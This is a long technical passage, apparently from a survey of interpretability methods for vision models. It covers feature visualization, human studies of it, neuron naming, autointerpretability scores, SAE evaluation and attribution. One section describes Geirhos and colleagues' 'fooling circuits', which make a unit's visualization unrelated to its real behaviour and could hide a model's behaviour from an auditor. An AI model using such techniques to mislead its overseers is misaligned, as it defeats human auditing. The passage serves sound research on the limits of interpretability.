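Gradient ascent on the activation alone usually produces fine, meaningless patterns that the unit still responds to strongly. Nothing in the objective requires the result to look like a photograph. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, and small changes to all of them can add up to a large change in activation. Olah and colleagues relate these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. They attribute part of the noise to layers that shrink the grid by skipping or pooling positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they say nobody fully understands it.

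To avoid unnatural images, one can maximise *f*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*), where the regulariser *R* penalises such images and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. One common penalty, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it removes noise but also discourages real edges. Another approach shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps, each with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%. They also treated the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies and adjusted the strength of each wave instead of each pixel, which slows the growth of fine detail.

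The strongest regularisers are learned priors. A separate network trained on real photographs generates the image, and gradient ascent searches only the images this network can produce. The results look the most realistic, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. Strong priors also bring back the problem with feathers and birds, because a generator trained on photographs will tend to put feathers on a bird.

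### From 2009 to diffusion models

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009, with very little regularisation. Most later papers added a way to make the pictures more natural. Researchers introduced total variation penalties in 2015. That year, Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google also introduced small random shifts in the work that led to DeepDream. DeepDream maximises a whole layer's squared activations, which exaggerates whatever patterns the layer already responds to. Researchers began using image generators in 2016, and the 2017 article by Olah and colleagues combined several of the simpler techniques into what became the standard method.

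*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) visualizes groups of neurons using MACO, a method Thomas Fel and colleagues published in 2023. MACO treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes the strength of each wave and adjusts only the phases, which determine where the waves line up, so the image cannot fill up with fine detail.

Recent methods use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Two methods from 2025, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, steer such a model with text prompts. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that a prompt loses whatever words do not capture. They use the activation of an SAE latent to guide the diffusion model directly, and they sample many images instead of looking for a single maximum. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of an image among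 natural images and *s*(*x*) is the latent's activation, they aim to sample from

*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) exp(*βs*(*x*))

With *β* = 0 the samples are natural images, and larger values of *β* favour stronger activations. Zhou and colleagues prove that, among all distributions with the same average activation, the one these samples come from is closest to the distribution of natural images, as measured by KL divergence.

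All of these methods rely on small changes to pixels. Synthesis is harder for text because there are no gradual steps between words.

### Do the pictures help people predict activations?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested the pictures on people. In each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one that activated a feature map in Inception v1 very strongly and one with an activation at the opposite extreme, and had to choose the strongly activating one. As a guide, participants saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images, which were either synthesized with the 2017 method or taken from the dataset.

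With synthesized references, the ten participants were right 82% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs, they were right 92% of the time, more confident, and almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 participants, who were shown the same display, accuracy was 72% with synthesized images and 91% with photographs. With only one reference image, it was about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants scored only slightly higher on feature maps picked for being easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones.

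The synthesized pictures were informative, but photographs found with a simple search were more informative. The photographs had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the comparison that matters, because explanations are mainly meant to help with natural inputs.

But Olah and colleagues had also claimed that synthesis separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. The square reduced the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Someone who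 knew that the unit responded to a dog's eye, and not to its whole face, should have been able to tell.

In the experiment, 323 crowd workers were right 60% of the time with no references, 68% with synthesized pictures and 67% with photographs. Two of the researchers also took the test and did slightly better with photographs (73%) than with synthesized pictures (69%). If synthesis isolates causes, people do not seem able to use that information, at least in this task.

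### Larger and newer models

Larger networks could be easier to interpret, because they have more neurons and so less need for superposition. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the first kind of test on nine vision models and 767 randomly chosen units, with more than 1,900 crowd workers. The models ranged from GoogLeNet (another name for Inception v1), with 6.8 million parameters, to a version of ConvNeXt with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images.

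With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for all nine models. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were somewhat harder. Synthesized pictures helped less than photographs for every model tested with both. The researchers left vision transformers out of this comparison because they found no satisfactory way to synthesize pictures for them. Much larger models have appeared since 2023. The study also examined only neurons and feature maps, so it provides little evidence about SAE latents.

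For two of the models, the researchers also made the task harder by replacing the most extreme test images with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell almost to chance with synthesized pictures. The scores of 80% and 90% therefore measure how well people recognise a unit's extremes, which is much easier than predicting its activation on typical images.

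### Pictures that have nothing to do with the unit

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that a unit's synthesized picture was unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. Suppose that unit *F* responds to feathers, and someone wants a unit that behaves like *F* but whose picture shows a donut. They need an existing unit *D* that responds to donuts and a small classifier *E* that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesized images, including the noise at the start. They then add three units:

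*B* = ReLU(*D* − *kE*)

*C* = ReLU(*F* + *kE* − *k*)

*A* = *B* + *C*

Here *k* is a large constant, such as 100. For a photograph with *F* = 5 and *D* = 2, *B* is ReLU(2 − 100) = 0 and *C* is ReLU(5 + 100 − 100) = 5, so *A* has the same activation as the feather unit. During synthesis *E* is 0, so *B* equals *D* and *C* is zero. Gradient ascent on *A* therefore maximises the donut unit and produces a picture of a donut.

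Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer of Inception v1, giving each class the picture of a different class. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification, they could make the pictures show the Mona Lisa.

Their other method does not need a classifier. Synthesized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the method adds a filter with a strongly negative bias, which keeps it at zero for photographs and lets it dominate the unit's response only at higher activations. In one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, this made the synthesized pictures for all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. A company could in principle use such methods to hide a model's behaviour from an auditor who relied on feature visualization.

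They also prove that pictures of a unit's extremes cannot guarantee good predictions, even when no one has tampered with the network. Suppose we know which images activate a unit most and least, and both activations. For any rule that predicts the unit's activation on other images from this information, there is a unit with the same extremes for which the rule is wrong on some image by at least half the unit's range. Always guessing the midpoint would do as well in the worst case. A second theorem shows that we cannot even be sure whether the activation for a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

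Two simple units illustrate the problem:

*P* = 0.99 × right + 0.01 × (1 − left)

*Q* = 0.01 × right + 0.99 × (1 − left)

*P* and *Q* both reach their maximum of 1 when the left pixel is black and the right one is white, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are reversed. Their pictures are therefore identical, but when both pixels are white, *P* is 0.99 and *Q* is 0.01. Geirhos and colleagues note that the theorems extend to top-activating examples, because knowing several maxima doesn't determine the rest of a function either.

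### The case for the defence

Geirhos and colleagues accept that manipulating networks with fooling circuits may be rare, so they also tested an unaltered Inception v1. They synthesized pictures for ten classes and compared their activations in each layer with those for photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the network, a synthesized cat and a photograph of something unrelated, such as an airplane, produced activations that were about equally dissimilar to those for a real cat. The activations for synthesized pictures became more similar to those for photographs of the same class only in the last third.

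Geirhos and colleagues checked whether any unfamiliar kind of image would fail this test, using photographs from two other datasets, one of which has no classes in common with the training data. Pairs of same-class photographs from these datasets produced much more similar activations than the synthesized pictures did, except in the last few layers. This is good evidence that the synthesized pictures activate the network in an unusual way, though it covers only last-layer units in one network.

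The theorems describe the worst case, so they are less damaging than they sound. Trained units may be more predictable than the counterexamples, and participants who scored 82% were clearly learning something from the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues answer that nobody knows how to tell in advance which units are predictable. The harder version of the 2023 experiment seems to me the more serious problem, because it found that even in ordinary networks, the extremes of a unit's activation range are a poor guide to the rest of it.

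Another worry is that regularisers make the pictures look meaningful when the units are not. *Possible research directions to improve the mechanistic explanation of neural networks* reports a reply from Chris Olah, the first author of the 2017 article, that his later Circuits project used only small shifts, rescalings and rotations as constraints, apart from an occasional penalty on fine detail for aesthetic reasons. Such mild constraints could hardly have produced a convincing dog's head by themselves. But the reply does not address the other problem, that the image that activates a unit most strongly reveals little about what activates it more weakly.

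Olah and colleagues never proposed relying on synthesized pictures alone, and one of their examples combines them with photographs. The picture synthesized for one unit looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they synthesized several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. However, showing people both kinds of image may not be enough. In the 2021 experiment, people shown five photographs and four synthesized pictures scored 67%, no better than with either kind alone. Synthesized pictures seem most useful for suggesting a hypothesis, which then needs testing on other images.

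### A unit that seems to detect dogs

Suppose the ten images that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs. In a dataset of 50,000 photographs, the unit has an activation of 8 on each of 50 photographs of dogs, 0.5 on each of 10,000 photographs of things like carpets, bread and teddy bears, and zero on the rest. The dogs account for only 400 of the unit's total activation of 5,400, or about 7%, even though the top ten images strongly suggest a "dog" unit. If the unit contributed to the output for a photograph of bread, it would be wrong to explain this by saying the network had detected a dog.

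The top ten images also leave out the dogs that barely activate the unit. If the dataset contains thousands of dogs, the unit's activation is low or zero for most of them, so it may respond to something more specific, such as a collar or a certain kind of fur. The choice of ten images is also arbitrary. The top 100 would include 50 images without dogs and suggest a different description. Zhou and colleagues criticise methods with a sharp cutoff for this kind of instability.

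Their sampling method would not fully solve the problem. With *β* = 1, an image with an activation of 8 becomes about 3,000 times more likely, and one with an activation of 0.5 only 1.6 times. If the dataset stands in for natural images, about 73% of the samples would show the 50 dogs, 8% would show the weakly activating images, and the remaining 19% would not activate the unit at all. A viewer would have trouble noticing the weak responses among that 19%.

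Weak activations matter in real networks too. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each feature map in ResNet-50 to zero and measured how this changed the network's accuracy and loss on 50,000 images. On average, the 15 most strongly activating images accounted for 0.26% of a feature map's total effect. That is roughly nine times their share of the dataset, so strong activations matter more per image, but they are rare. The top 10% of images accounted for 31% of the effect, and the bottom half accounted for 23%.

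One unit that Oikarinen and Weng examined activates most strongly for snow and skiing, and less strongly for dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at its top images would miss the animals. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit as a weighted sum of several concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations.

It also helps to show people, or a model standing in for them, what does not activate a unit. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Activation to Intervention* on SAE latents from two recent vision transformers. They gave a language model two similar photographs and had it predict which one activated a latent more. For DINOv3, one of the two transformers, and a dataset of bird photographs, the language model was right 66% of the time when given only top-activating examples and 73% when also given weakly activating ones.

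Gu and colleagues added a third kind of evidence, which combines real photographs with synthesis. They increased or decreased a latent's activation in a photograph's internal representation and used a separate decoder to turn the result back into an image. These edited images can show the difference between latents with almost identical top examples, such as one for the presence of a pattern and another for its density. The edited images raised the score for birds to 75%, and adding them to the strong and weak examples helped in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and model. With all three kinds of evidence, the judge still chose the wrong photograph in 24% to 31% of pairs.

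## Naming a feature, and testing whether the name is right

Suppose a latent activates on photographs of birds, and a person or program labels it "bird". The label is a guess about which inputs make the latent's activation high. A wrong label doesn't change the latent's direction or its activation on any input, but it makes every explanation that relies on the label false.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats a name as an approximation of the function from input to activation. Someone who knows the name should be able to tell which inputs activate the unit and which do not. Names can be tested this way, though the result depends heavily on how the test is set up.

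### Comparing a unit with labelled regions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) named units automatically by comparing them with image regions that people had already labelled. Its dataset, Broden, merges several image collections and covers about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most labels mark individual pixels, so a photograph of a cat might have one region labelled "cat" and a smaller one inside it labelled "leg".

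To name a unit in a convolutional network, the method first records the unit's feature map for every image and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the values exceed. It then enlarges each feature map to the size of the labelled image by interpolation and marks every position that reaches the threshold as active. For each concept, it counts the positions across the whole dataset that are both active and labelled with that concept (the intersection) and the positions that are active, labelled, or both (the union). The score is the intersection divided by the union, or IoU. The unit gets the name of the highest-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04.

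Suppose 100 cells are active, 150 cells have the label "bird", and 50 cells are in both groups. The union is 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 cells, so the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25. Half of the active cells are outside the bird and two thirds of the bird cells are inactive, but the score is six times the cutoff. With the same totals, the feature would be named "bird" even if only 10 cells were shared.

The low cutoff is partly justified because a unit can be active at no more than 0.5% of positions. If a concept covers 5% of the dataset, even a unit that is active only on that concept can score at most 0.1. Bau and colleagues also report that changing the cutoff affects how many units get names but hardly affects how networks compare.

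Network Dissection checked its automatic names with human raters, using an AlexNet image classifier trained to recognise places. The check covered units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because the Broden dataset has few words for the simple patterns that early units detect.

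A method that could name any direction would be uninformative, so Bau and colleagues also applied it to random directions. They rotated the activations of the last convolutional layer's 256 units, which mixes the units without losing information. The method then found 80% fewer distinct concepts, so some directions are easier to name than others.

The method's main weakness is its fixed vocabulary. If a unit detects something missing from Broden, the method can only give it the nearest available name or no name. A person had described one unit as "horizontal lines", but the method labeled it "crosswalk".

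### Names from a larger vocabulary

*CLIP-Dissect* replaces the labelled regions with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP converts images and texts into vectors, and an image and a caption that fits it get similar vectors. CLIP-Dissect first takes the dot product of every image's vector with every candidate word's vector, which gives a table of how well each word fits each image. It then records the unit's average activation on each image. Finally, it picks the word whose column in the table best matches the unit's activations, using a similarity measure that gives most weight to images that strongly activate the unit.

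The candidate names are usually the 20,000 most common English words, and nobody has to label any images. Naming all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 took four minutes.

Each unit in a classifier's last layer stands for a class, so a name proposed for the unit can be checked against that class. On 267 such units in a network that classifies places, CLIP-Dissect found exactly the right name for 58%, compared with 44% for Network Dissection with the same images and vocabulary. Hidden units have no known correct name, but CLIP-Dissect's names were a good match for about 65% of 500 hidden units chosen at random.

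A single word cannot describe a unit that responds to grass only when there are animals nearby. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which describes units in phrases. For each unit, crowd workers looked at 15 images showing the regions that most activated it and described what the regions had in common. A captioning model then learned from their 60,000 descriptions, which covered 20,000 units in seven networks.

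Captioning models tend to prefer vague phrases, because a vague phrase fits almost any set of images. MILAN therefore ranks each candidate description *d* for a set of regions *E* by

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − 0.2 log *p*(*d*)

Here *p*(*d* | *E*) is the probability that a person would describe these regions with *d*, and *p*(*d*) is the probability that a person would use *d* for any unit. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.06 and 0.0001. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −0.97, so the more specific phrase scores higher even though a person is less likely to use it for these regions.

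MILAN's descriptions agreed with human descriptions better than Network Dissection's on all four networks compared, but some of its errors were serious. It called brass instruments noodle dishes, described a unit for dog faces and cupcakes without mentioning the cupcakes, and sometimes described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region.

All three methods work from a fixed set of images, but MAIA (2024) can make new ones. It is an agent, which here means a vision-language model that writes and runs small programs to test its guesses. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA to name SAE latents. The agent can look up a latent's top-activating photographs, generate images from a text prompt, edit images, and measure the latent's activation on the results. For a suspected "bird" latent, it could generate a bird on a lawn and an empty branch and see which one activates the latent.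 After 25 rounds it must give a description.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's tools and gives the agent more freedom in writing experiments. The agent may still not try the experiment that would prove it wrong, and MAIA needed human supervision partly because it tended to look for confirmation. Agents are also hard to evaluate. A common test is whether an agent can reproduce a published analysis. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can pass by memorising the analysis or relying on superficial cues, and that the published analysis may itself be incomplete.

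### Names that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng give an example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit activates on the dogs and the cat, so the right name is "pet". The table compares four names.

| Name | Share of activating images that fit the name (recall) | Share of fitting images that activate the unit (precision) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
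| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". IoU gives only the right name a perfect score.

Perhaps the most common way to check a name is to show people a unit's top-activating images and ask whether the name fits. This measures only recall, so a name that is too broad can still pass. The raters in the Network Dissection study answered a question of this kind, so their 71% includes any such names.

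Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring names. They started with correct labels, then either removed half at random, to imitate a name that is too narrow, or added as many again at random, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 passed, including IoU and ordinary correlation. Most of the others failed because they work poorly for units that rarely activate. If a unit is active on one image in 1,000, doubling the labels lowers plain accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%.

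### Predicting activations from a description

The autointerpretability score tests a description by using it to make predictions. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed it for text. One language model, the explainer, sees passages together with a neuron's activation on each token and writes a description. Another, the simulator, sees the description and some passages without the activations, and predicts the activation on each token. If the true activations are *a<sub>i</sub>* with average *ā*, and the predictions are *p<sub>i</sub>* with average *p̄*, the score is their correlation:

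score = Σ(*a<sub>i</sub>* − *ā*)(*p<sub>i</sub>* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a<sub>i</sub>* − *ā*)² · Σ(*p<sub>i</sub>* − *p̄*)²)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and useless predictions score around 0. The simulator doesn't have to get the scale right. Predictions of 1, 2 and 3 for true activations of 10, 20 and 30 score 1.

The method can run without a person, so it can cover a whole network. OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe and score every neuron in the language model GPT-2, and published the results with a warning that the descriptions were imperfect.

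The score also depends on which passages the simulator sees. Researchers often mix strongly activating passages with random ones, because a purely random sample might contain no activations. EleutherAI, a research group, describes a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but random passages rarely contain "stop", so the mistake usually doesn't lower the score. When Oikarinen and colleagues doubled the number of labels by adding some at random, ordinary correlation fell in almost every case. With a sample of 25 top-activating and 25 random inputs, it fell in only 60% of cases.

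*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, testing whether each neuron activated on all the texts that referred to the described concept and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates. Interventions on the neurons also gave little evidence that they played the causal role their descriptions implied.

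### Low scores for image dictionaries

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the score to SAEs trained on image patches. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a vision-language model caption each square. They then gave one of Google's Gemma language models the captions for five images that strongly activated a latent, along with the activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and had it describe the latent. Given this description and the captions for ten more images, five strongly activating and five random, the same model predicted the activation in each of the 160 squares.

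The study scored up to 200 latents in each of 27 configurations, which combined three types of SAE with three vision models and three datasets. The table gives the range over the nine configurations for each type of SAE. A matching pursuit SAE picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what remains unexplained.

| Type of SAE | Share of latents active per patch | Reconstruction (*R*²) | Mean autointerpretability score |
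|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 50% | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 |

All 27 dictionaries reconstructed the activations well, but the descriptions predicted them poorly. *R*² is the fraction of variance explained. A TopK dictionary could explain 95% of the variance in a vision model's activations, while the descriptions of its latents had an average *R*² of only 0.02.

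These results don't show that image features in general are hard to name. Each dictionary had 12,288 latents, and the standard SAEs had about 6,000 active on every patch, which is hardly sparse. The only type with less than 1% active had the best scores overall. The captions also lose visual detail, and Chiaburu and colleagues accept that the captions or the language model, rather than the latent, could cause a low score. Still, the captions did carry useful information, since randomly shuffling them in one configuration reduced the mean score from 0.35 to about zero.

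Other measures of interpretability disagreed with each other, so they did not settle the matter. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other, did not correlate strongly with the autointerpretability score. Across all the metrics, only three pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction, and in two of these the relationship was the opposite of what the researchers expected. Two papers that each report a different metric could therefore rank the same dictionaries quite differently.

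Chiaburu and colleagues also checked their score against people. Sixteen participants gave usable answers about two latents, one for branches and one for water. For each latent, they looked at five images with the activations marked, wrote a description, and predicted whether the activation in ten more images would be low, medium or high. The language model's performance on each image correlated with the participants' at 0.62 over 14 images, excluding six on which the latent was not active.

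The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anywhere from very weak to strong. The images also came from only two latents, both with unusually clear subjects and among the most active in the dictionary. The survey is encouraging, but it can't show that the score agrees with human judgement for the thousands of other latents.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is right. Gemma described one latent from a dataset of bird photographs as responding to green vegetation, and the description scored 0.76. But one of the squares Gemma had used to write it showed blue sky and white clouds, and the latent's activation there was 6, compared with 5 for a square of grass. The latent may respond to the background behind the bird, which is often green in these photographs.

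### A "bird" latent that responds to branches

A wrong name can match a latent's activations closely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that, of 1,000 photographs, 180 show birds on branches, 20 show birds elsewhere, and 20 show branches without birds. A latent has an activation of 1 whenever there is a branch and 0 otherwise, so it is active on 200 photographs.

Suppose a latent named "bird" is active on 200 photographs, and 180 of them are among the 200 photographs in the set that show birds. About nine of the latent's top ten images will show birds. The union is 200 + 200 − 180 = 220 photographs, so the IoU is 180/220, or 0.82. The correlation is about 0.88, twice the best mean score in Chiaburu and colleagues' study. IoU and correlation both passed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, so the choice of score is not at fault.

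"Branch" would score 1 on both measures, but only if someone proposed it. Network Dissection can't propose a word outside its vocabulary, and a captioning model trained on human descriptions will probably mention the bird first. If birds and branches always appeared together, "bird" and "branch" would both score 1.

In a test set with equal numbers of birds on branches, birds elsewhere, empty branches and photographs with neither, the correlation for "bird" would be zero. Such a set is easy to assemble once someone suspects that the feature responds to branches, but it is much harder to guard against confusions that nobody has thought of.

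In Chiaburu and colleagues' survey, the real latent for branches came from a dataset in which every photograph shows a bird. Most participants recognised the branches, but one thought the activation might relate to the bird's habitat or size.

If the hypothetical latent raised the logit for "bird", it would do so just as much for an empty branch and not at all for a bird on a lawn.

### Editing one attribute at a time

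One way to test whether a latent responds to the bird or the branch is to edit one and keep the other. If replacing the branch with a wire eliminates the activation but removing the bird does not, "branch" is the better name. If either edit alone eliminates the activation, the latent may respond only to the combination.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, turned this idea into a test for whole dictionaries. They used photographs that people had already labelled, including bird photographs with labels such as "striped belly". For each label, they looked for latents that were active on the same photographs, and measured the match with the F1 score. This is twice the number of photographs that have the label and also activate the latent, divided by the number that have the label plus the number that activate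 the latent. A label could also match a group of up to three latents, which counted as active if any of them was. This allows for feature splitting, such as when one latent responds to stripes and another to bellies.

They then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect. In the bird pictures, a plain breast might become spotted while the pose and background stayed the same. In a second set showing everyday scenes, the generator removed an object such as an umbrella or a car. The researchers checked the edits with a classifier and by hand.

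If the latents that match a label respond to the attribute, those for the added attribute should switch on and those for the removed attribute should switch off. TAPAScore is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second. Suppose edits change 100 birds from plain to spotted. The latents for "spotted" switch on in 60 pairs and off in 5, an average change of +0.55. The latents for "plain" switch on in 10 and off in 40, an average change of −0.30. The score is 0.55 − (−0.30) = 0.85. Latents that did not change with the edits would score 0.

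Klotz and colleagues first checked whether the scores could tell a trained SAE from an untrained one, much as Korznikov and colleagues had done for language models. TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and for random activations, and the matching score also dropped clearly. The monosemanticity score barely changed. Another established metric separated the three cases on the everyday scenes but not on the bird photographs, and a third was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. This check is a low bar, but a high score on a metric that fails it is not evidence that training found meaningful features.

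The researchers also varied the size of the dictionary from 128 to 4,096 latents. A larger dictionary has more chances to match a label by luck, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Even after this correction, larger dictionaries often matched the labels better while responding worse to the edits. This was clearest for TopK on the bird photographs, where the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 latents while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries seem to contain more latents that, like the invented "bird" latent, track a label through something that usually accompanies it.

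The pattern had exceptions. On the bird photographs, the two measures rose and fell together for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and JumpReLU's response to edits stayed fairly stable. On the everyday scenes, Matryoshka's response kept improving up to 2,048 latents but stayed weaker than the other types' responses. Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries, which is reasonable for these datasets but may not carry over to models that must represent far more than birds and household objects.

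The test can only cover attributes that people have labelled and a generator can edit. It also checks whether a latent responds to the named attribute, but not whether it responds to anything else. A latent that responds to both spotted breasts and gravel could do well on the edited birds, because it would activate whenever a breast became spotted. But "spotted breast" would describe only half of what activates it. Finding the response to gravel would take a search through the latent's activations on ordinary photographs, including weak activations.

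## Measuring how much a feature contributed to an output

Knowing what activates a feature does not tell us whether the feature mattered to a particular output. The claim that a network "used the stripes" can mean three things. It can mean that stripes are present in the network's activations, which only requires that the stripes feature is active or that a classifier could detect stripes from the layer's activations. It can mean that the output is sensitive to stripes, so that making the feature slightly stronger or weaker would change the output. Or it can mean that the output depended on stripes and would have been different without them.

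A network can represent something that does not affect its output, such as the colour of the bars in Schrouff and colleagues' experiment. An output can also be sensitive to a feature that contributed nothing to it. For example, adding grass to a photograph of a zebra on bare sand would raise the zebra logit, but the original logit did not depend on grass because the photograph contained none.

### Splitting the zebra's score

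In the zebra example, each logit is a sum of activations multiplied by weights, so we can read off what each feature added.

| Feature | Added to "zebra" | Added to "horse" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2.4 | −2.0 | +4.4 |
| Horse-shaped body | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| Grass | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total | 4.2 | 0.4 | +3.8 |

The body feature raises the zebra logit by 1.2, so it helps explain why the network answered "zebra". But it raises the horse logit by more, so it counts against zebra when the two answers are compared. Its contribution is positive in the first case and negative in the second, and both signs are correct. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so a feature that added 5 to both would look like the main reason for either answer but wouldn't affect the choice between them.

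We can check the split by ablation, which means removing a feature's activation and seeing how the output changes. Without stripes, the zebra logit falls to 1.8 and the horse logit rises to 2.4. The probability of "zebra" drops from 98% to 35%, and the network's answer changes to "horse". The probability of "zebra" is still 97% without grass, and it rises to 99% without the horse-shaped body.

The calculation is this simple only because the last layer is linear. The contributions add up to the logit, and each one equals the drop in the logit that ablating the feature would cause. Features in earlier layers affect the output through nonlinear functions, so neither property is guaranteed for them.

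### Gradient times activation

A common way to deal with those nonlinear functions is to pretend that they are straight lines. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is a feature's activation and *y* is the logit, the estimated contribution is

contribution of *i* = *a<sub>i</sub>* × ∂*y*/∂*a<sub>i</sub>*

The program runs the network on the input and records the activations. It then uses backpropagation to calculate how much a small change in each activation would change the logit, and multiplies each gradient by the matching activation. One backward pass covers every feature in the layer. For a direction *d* with strength *z*, such as an SAE latent, the contribution is *z* times the dot product of the gradient with *d*. To explain a choice between two answers, the program can use the difference between their logits instead of a single logit.

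In the last layer of the zebra example, the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to stripes is the weight, 1.2, and multiplying it by the stripes activation, 2.0, gives the exact contribution of 2.4. In earlier layers, the method takes the slope at the current activation and assumes that it stays the same down to zero. Attribution graphs for language models chain many such local estimates.

Suppose a later neuron combines stripes with a second feature for an upright mane, and that the score it passes on is

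score = 1 − ReLU(1 − stripes − mane)

The score rises with the evidence but cannot exceed 1. If both features have an activation of 1, the score is 1 and a small change in either feature does not affect it. Both gradients are therefore zero, so gradient times activation assigns both features a contribution of zero, even though the score would be zero without them.

### From feature maps to a heatmap

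Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, applies a similar calculation to the feature maps of a convolutional network. For class *c*, it first gives each feature map *A<sup>k</sup>* a single weight, which is the average gradient of the logit *y<sup>c</sup>* over all *Z* positions in the map:

*α<sub>k</sub>* = (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> ∂*y<sup>c</sup>*/∂*A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>*

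It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

heatmap = ReLU(Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *α<sub>k</sub>A<sup>k</sup>*)

The heatmap is as coarse as the feature maps, often 14 × 14, and must be enlarged to fit the photograph. In a network like Zhou and colleagues' GoogLeNet, where the logit is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps, the weights *α<sub>k</sub>* equal the network's own weights up to a constant factor. For such a network, the heatmap without the ReLU divides the logit exactly among the positions. For other networks, Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weights as a "partial linearization" of everything after the chosen layer.

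To see what a heatmap leaves out, suppose that the activations in the zebra example are averages over three positions in the photograph.

| Position | Stripes | Body | Grass | Zebra map | Horse map before ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 6 | 2.5 | 0 | 9.2 | −2.5 |
| Muzzle | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Foreground | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The two maps average 4.2 and 0.4, which are the two logits. The heatmap for "zebra" correctly marks the flank, but the value there, 9.2, combines 7.2 from stripes with 2.0 from the body. Grad-CAM computes each feature's contribution separately but keeps only their sum. In the heatmap for "horse", the ReLU makes the flank blank, even though it contains the strongest evidence against that answer.

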